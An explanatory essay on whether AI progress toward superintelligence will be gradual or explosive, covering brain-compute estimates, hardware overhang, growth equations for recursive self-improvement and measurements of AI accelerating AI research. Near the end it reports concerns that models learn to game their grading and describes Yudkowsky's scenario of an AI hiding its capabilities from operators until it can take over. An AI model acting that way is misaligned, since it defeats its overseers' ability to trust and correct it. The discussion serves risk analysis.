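The best-known argument that a program can't have a mind is in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The person could give perfect answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that understanding takes more than running a program.

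The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive, for example on the way cells constantly regulate and rebuild themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers, who disagrees, imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person would go on behaving normally, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that their experience would fade without their noticing. Seth doubts that any chip could do everything a neuron does.

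This dispute is mostly about consciousness, or whether a system has any experience, while AGI and superintelligence concern what a system can do. Searle's room gives perfect answers, and Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate things. Even if both are right, a machine with no experience could still outthink everyone.

Living matter would limit intelligence itself only if cells did something useful that chips couldn't practically do. The technology writer Kevin Kelly comes close to claiming this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium. In theory, any general-purpose computer can run any computation, but Kelly points out that this assumes unlimited time and memory. He thinks the material matters in practice, so only something like wet brain tissue will think in a very human way at a useful speed. He concludes that silicon minds will be unlike ours, and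 he considers this their main advantage. An AI that thinks differently from us could still do physics or write software.

### A body

In the 1980s and 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence grows out of acting in the world, and built simple insect-like robots to show how much they could do without an internal model of their surroundings. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has more recently made an argument about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the roughly two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone, about as much data as the text used to train a very large LLM. LeCun concludes that training on text will never produce human-level AI.

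People blind from birth are a problem for this argument, because they miss almost all of that data and still learn to reason, do mathematics and write books. They do have other senses, and they can act on the world and learn from the results, so their example doesn't show that a mind needs no body. LLMs are better evidence for that, because they have become good at programming and mathematics without one. They also have an environment of a sort when they run code or play the games in ARC-AGI-3. A body probably matters a lot for repairing a boiler and much less for the intellectual work that defines AGI.

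### Kelly's other doubts

Kelly also rejects the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns when no person could. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects every mind to involve trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do nothing especially well.

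AGI doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, because an AI could match people at one kind of work after another, and several systems could do this together. The trade-offs between abilities have also turned out milder than Kelly expected. One LLM can now translate, program and answer legal questions, which used to take separate systems. Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, which makes it useful to combine many test results into one score, as the research institute Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. But Kelly is right that abilities can be very uneven, as ARC-AGI-3 results show.

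In 2017 he also found that AI's inputs were growing exponentially, but he found no evidence that its intelligence was. He quoted the futurist Ray Kurzweil as saying that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort. Some recent data fit this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while the compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year. However, the shape of the curve depends on the units, and progress measured by METR's time horizons has been exponential.

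Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading existing papers and thinking hard. The experiments can't go faster than the cells age, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and then somebody has to check it against reality.

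The need for physical experiments is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer within a week. It is a weaker objection where the experiments are themselves computations, as they were for AlphaZero. Kelly is right that inventing better minds also takes data and trial and error, but most AI experiments run on computers, so their speed depends largely on the computing power available.

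### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its main method is to estimate how much computation would reproduce what the brain's parts do. A simple version assumes that about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons each pass on one signal a second, and that a computer needs 10 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. The total is then 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith considers estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters.

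Another method estimates the computing power needed for a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

Physics also suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, but considers it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computing power than this limit.

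Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Both estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. A more efficient program might need less computing power than the brain does. A computer also needs enough memory and has to move data fast enough. One researcher who simulated a brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. He didn't have that much, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

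Training an AI also takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The closest human equivalent of a training run is a person's upbringing and education. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

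### What thirty years of thinking would cost

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the thirty-year figure. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they use, so larger runs may well have happened since.

Almost anyone can rent the chips for a smaller run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or a month on a thousand chips. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 per chip-hour, so the run would cost about $1 million to $5 million. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power.

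| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Compared with Grok 4's training | Rough cost to rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/50,000 | $10,000–$50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | $1 million–$5 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | $100 million–$500 million |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times as much | $1 trillion–$5 trillion |

Even at the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, companies have already done training runs that used more computation than a human brain does during an upbringing. Yet Grok 4 was worse than people at many things. Today's methods may learn much less efficiently than brains do, or the brain may do more computing than Carlsmith thinks. A baby also starts with a great deal that it inherits from evolution, which took far more computation than anything in the table. A learning method as good as the brain's might need only 10²⁴ FLOP to train an AI, but finding that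 method could take much more.

### Hardware overhang

If such a method exists, there is already a large hardware overhang. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the power available to the site's computing hardware from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. The whole city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts of electricity on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

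At the same 40 percent efficiency, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour, if somebody found a way to divide the work among all its chips. It could then run around 600,000 copies of the trained AI, each doing as much computing as a human brain. Thirty years of learning takes as much computing as thirty years of running, so a group with far fewer chips that trained the AI in a month could run 360 copies on the same chips. Each copy would need two or three H100s, which together rent for roughly $4 to $17 an hour. In practice, chips often run an AI less efficiently than they train it, because they spend time waiting for data from memory.

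AI Impacts describes a general argument that, by the time someone finds a design for AGI, there should be enough hardware to train many AGIs and run vast numbers of them. The reasoning is that finding a design probably takes more computing power than training one AGI, and training one takes more than running it.

Gradualists reply that data-centre chips are too valuable to leave idle, and that developers buy more whenever it is profitable. If extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would be using an enormous amount of it long before AGI. They would also try a new method on a few chips first, fix its faults, and give it more computing power only as the results improved. AI Impacts adds that running many copies of a new AI wouldn't cause a jump by itself, since they would replace many copies of a slightly worse AI. The exception would be a new design that is much better than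 anything before it.

This seems right about how developers would proceed, but it doesn't show that they would need much time. Going from a run of 10²² FLOP to one the size of Grok 4's takes almost seven years at the usual fivefold growth a year, but a new method could use computers that already exist. If each run were ten times as large as the last and took two months to prepare, carry out and check, five runs would reach that size in ten months, and developers would still see every intermediate stage.

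The overhang doesn't belong to a single company, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is for rent, at least in theory, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes large clusters of chips as hard to rent. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the listings changed over that time. A shortage like this would slow down a newcomer much more than a company that can move chips from one project to another.

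The overhang could become more important if spending levels off. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys about 49 percent more chip performance each year. Multiplied together, these account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute, most of which comes from higher spending. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow by only about half each year, and a big advance would be more likely to need a better method. That method could then use the hardware already built.

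### Repeating what somebody has already done

AI abilities become cheap very quickly once they exist. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could get 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. The cost falls about 75-fold a year at first, but less than fivefold a year after two years.

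Other ways of measuring the price give very different results. In Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which covers 3,208 models, the posted price of the same model fell by only about 10 percent a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write so much more text. The choice of tests also affects the estimates. When Zhu left out tests that models might have seen in training, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed a lot. Roodman and Bye also rely on test scores, so the 13-fold figure could have a similar weakness. That figure is best read as the falling cost of matching an old score, and somebody who wants the best work available today won't see savings like that.

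Training an old model again, like using one, has become much cheaper. The *‘experience curve’ directory*, a reading list on how costs fall with experience, includes a project that reproduced GPT-2, OpenAI's LLM from 2019, in 24 hours on one machine with eight H100s for $672. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who ran that project, later matched GPT-2's ability for about $73. He estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, so the cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

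Larger models are still expensive. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and repeating that run would now cost between $300,000 and $1.5 million at the rental prices above. GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would now cost at least $10 million. By June 2025, developers had announced more than 30 models trained with that much compute, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

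Nobody would repeat the old training runs exactly, because better methods need less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to develop an equally capable model falls about threefold each year, and notes that DeepSeek's V3 took a tenth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates that put the yearly reduction at three- to fourfold. It treats getting more out of each chip as a separate kind of saving, which takes a lot of work and always reaches a limit. As a result of these savings, Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

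People who repeat a result have big advantages over those who first achieved it. They know it is possible, they can usually read about the methods, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one. These falling costs therefore show how quickly an ability would spread after a breakthrough, but not that a small group could afford to make one.

### Could a small group get there first?

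Epoch AI compares companies' research budgets with their spending on training, and points out that the final training run is only the last step of a long and costly exploration. Many earlier runs test ideas, many of which fail. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive single run has cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Total spending is far higher. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend in about an hour the $5 million it might cost to rent thirty years of brain-like computing.

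But finding a new idea can take little computing power. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto set off the deep learning boom with an image-recognition network called AlexNet, which they trained in under a week on two graphics cards made for gaming. The Google team behind the transformer trained its larger model in three and a half days on eight chips. Grok 4's training took about 20 million times as much compute as that model's. So a small group can discover something important. In both cases, though, the first version did one narrow job, labelling pictures or translating sentences, and it took years and much larger computers to find out what more the idea could do.

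A group that wanted to build AGI by itself would need a method that was efficient from the start. If the method needed 10²² FLOP, a hobbyist with some savings could afford it. Byrnes's small-team scenario assumes about that much or less. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford it. But first versions are usually inefficient. If the group's program used a hundred times as much computing as the brain, a $5 million project would become a $500 million one, and the group would have to persuade investors or a large company to pay for it. Several other people would then know about the method.

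An accident on a small machine is therefore more likely to produce a clue than an AGI. A student might change a learning rule and find that a tiny network now needs a hundredth of the usual data. The student could easily dismiss this as a bug, or not realise what it meant. If a large company added the same rule to its next big model, hoping for a modest saving, it would be training that model with hundreds of times as much computing as a brain may use in thirty years. The company would be much more likely to get something nobody there expected.

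## Does progress stay gradual once AI does AI research?

Large AI companies now hand many of their experiments to LLM agents that work by themselves. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By Anthropic's own figures, cited in Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

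Recursive self-improvement has begun, at least in the weak sense that AI helps people build its successors. Whether progress stays gradual depends on how much each improvement adds to the next and how long each round takes.

### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for feedback of this kind:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ʳ

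Here *A* is some measure of AI's ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *c* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *r* determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. Doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

The table shows what happens if *A* starts at 1, *c* is 1, and time is in years.

| *r* | Kind of growth | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
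|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.72 | 22,000 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | No finite value | — |

All four curves start out rising equally fast. When *r* is below 1, *A* keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. When *r* is 1, the percentage stays the same. When *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and *A* passes every finite number before a fixed date. With *r* at 2, *A* reaches 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years. Mathematicians call the point where the curve becomes vertical a singularity.

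Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI ability to become infinite. Population growth also stops eventually, when food or space runs out, but an exponential can still describe its early years very well. A hyperbola could likewise describe AI progress for a short time but over a huge range of abilities.

### Returns to software research

Whether *r* is above or below 1 is partly an empirical question. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to answer it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. They also call this number *r*, but it is a different quantity from Ord's.

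The two are related through a standard model of research, which Ord writes as

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *A* is now the efficiency of the software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because two researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. *β* is above 0, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Once AIs do all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so *L* rises in step with *A*. The total exponent on *A* is then 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is Ord's *r*. Eth and Davidson's *r* is roughly *λ*/*β*.

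Both numbers are above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, but their values differ. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, for example, Ord's *r* is 1.1 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.2.

Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in algorithms that their *r* is probably above 1, although they were far from certain. A companion paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), uses a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes values well below and well above the threshold of 1, so we can't tell from the evidence whether the loop would accelerate or fade.

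Even a value above the threshold doesn't necessarily mean a sudden explosion. In the example where Ord's *r* is 1.1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take about three years and nine months, instead of the five years they would take at a constant pace. The curve becomes vertical only after seven and a half years. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

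Ord points out that this is a model of efficiency, so it describes an explosion in the amount of research labour and leaves out any increase in how intelligent each AI is. It may underestimate what would happen, since AIs could work on improving both efficiency and intelligence.

### Why the generation time matters

AI development happens in rounds, although the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. In each round, a person or an AI has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and get that system working before it can contribute to the next round. Each round takes some time, called the generation time, and adds a finite amount of improvement.

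Ord shows that the result changes if AI improves in rounds of fixed length. Suppose each round takes a year and adds *A*² to ability *A*, which corresponds to an *r* of 2. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish by any date.

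That is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … to be finite, where *Tₙ* is the length of the *n*th round. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the generation time goes to zero, but the sum still grows without limit. A million rounds take about fourteen years. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

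The other condition, that the total improvement has no upper limit, is easy to meet. Adding the same small amount in every round is enough if there are infinitely many rounds. Ord concludes that an explosion of this kind depends much more on how short the rounds become than on how much each one adds.

Ord takes an example that AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on them take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

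Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings happen on schedule, and computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. From then on, every doubling takes three months, so growth is an ordinary but very steep exponential that multiplies speed by 16 every year. Computers are 32 times as fast at the end of year four, when they would have become infinitely fast without the limit, and 512 times as fast a year later.

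Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a lower limit. Replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades, and designing a better way to pretrain an LLM takes months. An agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it rewrote its own software while its LLM stayed the same. But such short rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves.

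Ord therefore thinks an explosion might have several phases. Progress would first be exponential at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, the rounds would get shorter and progress would speed up. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would be exponential again, but faster, and it would finally level off as AI approached some limit on ability.

Companies and governments would find sixteenfold growth each year about as hard to keep up with as a singularity, even though it isn't one. Ord makes a similar point about AI that only made research ten times as fast. Progress would follow a curve of the same shape, with no explosion in the mathematical sense, but each year would bring what used to take a decade.

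### Measures that shoot up

An apparent explosion can also come from the choice of measure. Engineers often record how long a machine runs, on average, before it fails. Similarly, an AI with 99 percent accuracy completes about a hundred tasks per mistake. If its accuracy rises to 99.9 percent, the figure rises to about a thousand, and at 100 percent it becomes infinite, even though the AI has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

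Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the sort of computer work in METR's tests, but it could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly by rating and exponentially by odds. A logarithmic scale would still show a singularity, since the logarithm of something that becomes infinite also becomes infinite, but it can easily hide the milder acceleration that Ord considers more likely.

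No measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is coming, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels AI hasn't reached yet. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly the rounds are getting shorter.

### Reasons to expect the loop to weaken

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could stay fast for long. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that research can't go faster than its slowest necessary part. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.

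Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing has often led to only steady gains in performance, as in chess. He also thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have provided.

The growth equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, through *β*, so that objection is about how large *β* is. The argument from chess depends on using ratings instead of odds. The argument about bottlenecks is stronger, because Eth and Davidson estimated returns from a period when researchers and computing power grew together. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips for their experiments, the returns could be much lower.

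Ramez Naam (2026), a science-fiction author and technology writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the work. He argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

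In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also accepts that AI is speeding up AI research. Lambert expects a year or more of rapid progress as coding assistants make large training projects easier, but no fast takeoff.

### Is AI research more like mathematics?

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the comparison with other sciences is misleading. Patel changed position in 2026 after watching AI go from high-school competitions to solving, in 88 hours, a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. AI has been much better at settling clearly stated questions than at proposing new theories. Patel argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a change improves a model and don't much care why.

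The transformer is Patel's example of what a persistent search might find. Before 2017, researchers had already identified its main component, a way of letting a network use information from anywhere in a long text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have combined the pieces two years earlier. If other useful combinations of existing ideas remain untried, agents that test thousands of them could make rapid progress without any deep new insight.

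Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses readers' criticisms of this argument, which overlap with some of Thorstad's and Naam's. One reader objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure, because an AI that pursues a poor measure will learn to cheat. Patel replies that good measures already exist. For pretraining, researchers can measure a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. They can test more general ability by giving a model an unfamiliar video game, or by checking whether a model that knows nothing from after 1700 can work out general relativity.

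Patel also answers the objection that AI can't easily produce the data that progress depends on. In a study Patel commissioned, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvements in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in the subjects the text covers. An AI that can do their job could therefore improve the data too.

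These are good replies to the claim that AI can't tell whether its research is succeeding, but they do less to answer Thorstad's point about bottlenecks or Naam's about the strength of the loop. A low pretraining loss is easy to check, but someone still has to train the model, and the most informative tests may require the largest and slowest training runs. Patel still expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

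### What AI can do in research

METR's latest results support part of Patel's argument. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

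The curve has become steeper, but no single model is far from it. The earlier and later rates are hard to compare exactly because the tasks changed. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

Models did much worse when a task called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this is a weakness when AI does that research, and Patel's list of ready-made measures only partly addresses it.

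OpenAI has found similar unevenness in its own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000 worth.

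These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. A team that automates half its tasks may spend more time on the other half. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect on progress. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

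METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

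The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Models already score close to the maximum on many of the tests. The tests also cover well-specified tasks, so the effect on other kinds of work could be smaller.

Readers can't check the most important evidence, because METR had to let Anthropic remove confidential information, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. That is a reason for caution, although METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions. The acceleration surprised some experts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026,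 according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment is now fairly good evidence against that, at least for one company, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the nuclear pile analogy, each human improvement ends up worth 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, so this speed-up would correspond to a *k* of about 0.4, well below the critical value of 1. The comparison is crude, since some of the gain may be a one-off benefit from adopting better tools. Still, Christiano expected to see this kind of early speed-up before a takeoff.

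Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. The reasoning has several steps:

- Progress comes from more compute as well as better methods. Suppose methods used to provide 60 percent of it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for total progress to double.
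- Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, and the supply of computing power hasn't changed, the work has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about seven times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their own work about twelve times. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. If the gains compound, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

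The same calculation also supports the sceptics. It implies that research work now goes ten times as fast but progress only twice as fast, so the bottlenecks Thorstad described are already cancelling most of the gain. To double the pace of progress again, AI would have to make the work roughly four to nine times faster still, unless it also found ways to run experiments with less computing power. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

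### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal measure of ability had been rising steadily. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

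A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. AI could be important in keeping progress on its old trend, as Naam suggests, without pushing it above that trend. The situation may also have changed within weeks. But for now the October report deserves more weight, because it describes measurements while the interview gives an executive's impression. The speed-up at Anthropic may not yet have reached every leading company.

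Outsiders can also get the timing wrong because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models seemed to show a single step up with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but progress looked like it was still accelerating when unreleased models were included. Ord worries that self-improvement could make the gap between successive public models much larger. Outsiders might then see a series of jumps even if progress inside the company were smooth.

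METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

### Christiano's forecast

In November 2026 Christiano, long the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he is concerned because training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

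This need not be a conversion to Yudkowsky's side, because gradual progress can be very fast. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a time horizon of 27 hours to one of 2,000 takes just over six doublings, or about 22 months at METR's current rate. AI could therefore go from tasks that take a person a few days to tasks that take a year without any discontinuity, and well within Christiano's three years.

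The consequences can also be abrupt even if an AI's abilities grow gradually. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI waits until it can hide everything from its operators. The training problem that worries Christiano makes this more likely, because an AI that has learned to satisfy its graders could look safe until then.

His forecast is harder to reconcile with the economic half of his old view. No large economy is growing at close to the 19 percent a year that his test for a slow takeoff requires. If AI took over in the next three years, world output might not have finished its four-year doubling by then, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of an economy that grows normally until the end. His prediction that AI's abilities would improve smoothly has held up better than his prediction of early and obvious effects on the economy.

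### More experiments, more accidents?

Automated research could produce accidental breakthroughs just by running more experiments. Suppose one experiment in 100,000 gives an important result that nobody was looking for. A team that runs 1,000 experiments a year has about a 1 percent chance of finding one in that time. If agents let the team run 100,000 a year, the chance rises to 63 percent.

In practice the increase would be smaller, because many automated experiments are variations on each other. In LLM-guided evolutionary searches, for example, much of the effort goes into adjusting settings, and testing a thousand slightly different learning rates is unlikely to produce a thousand distinct findings. Agents that work toward clear metrics may also explore less widely than people who get bored and try something odd.

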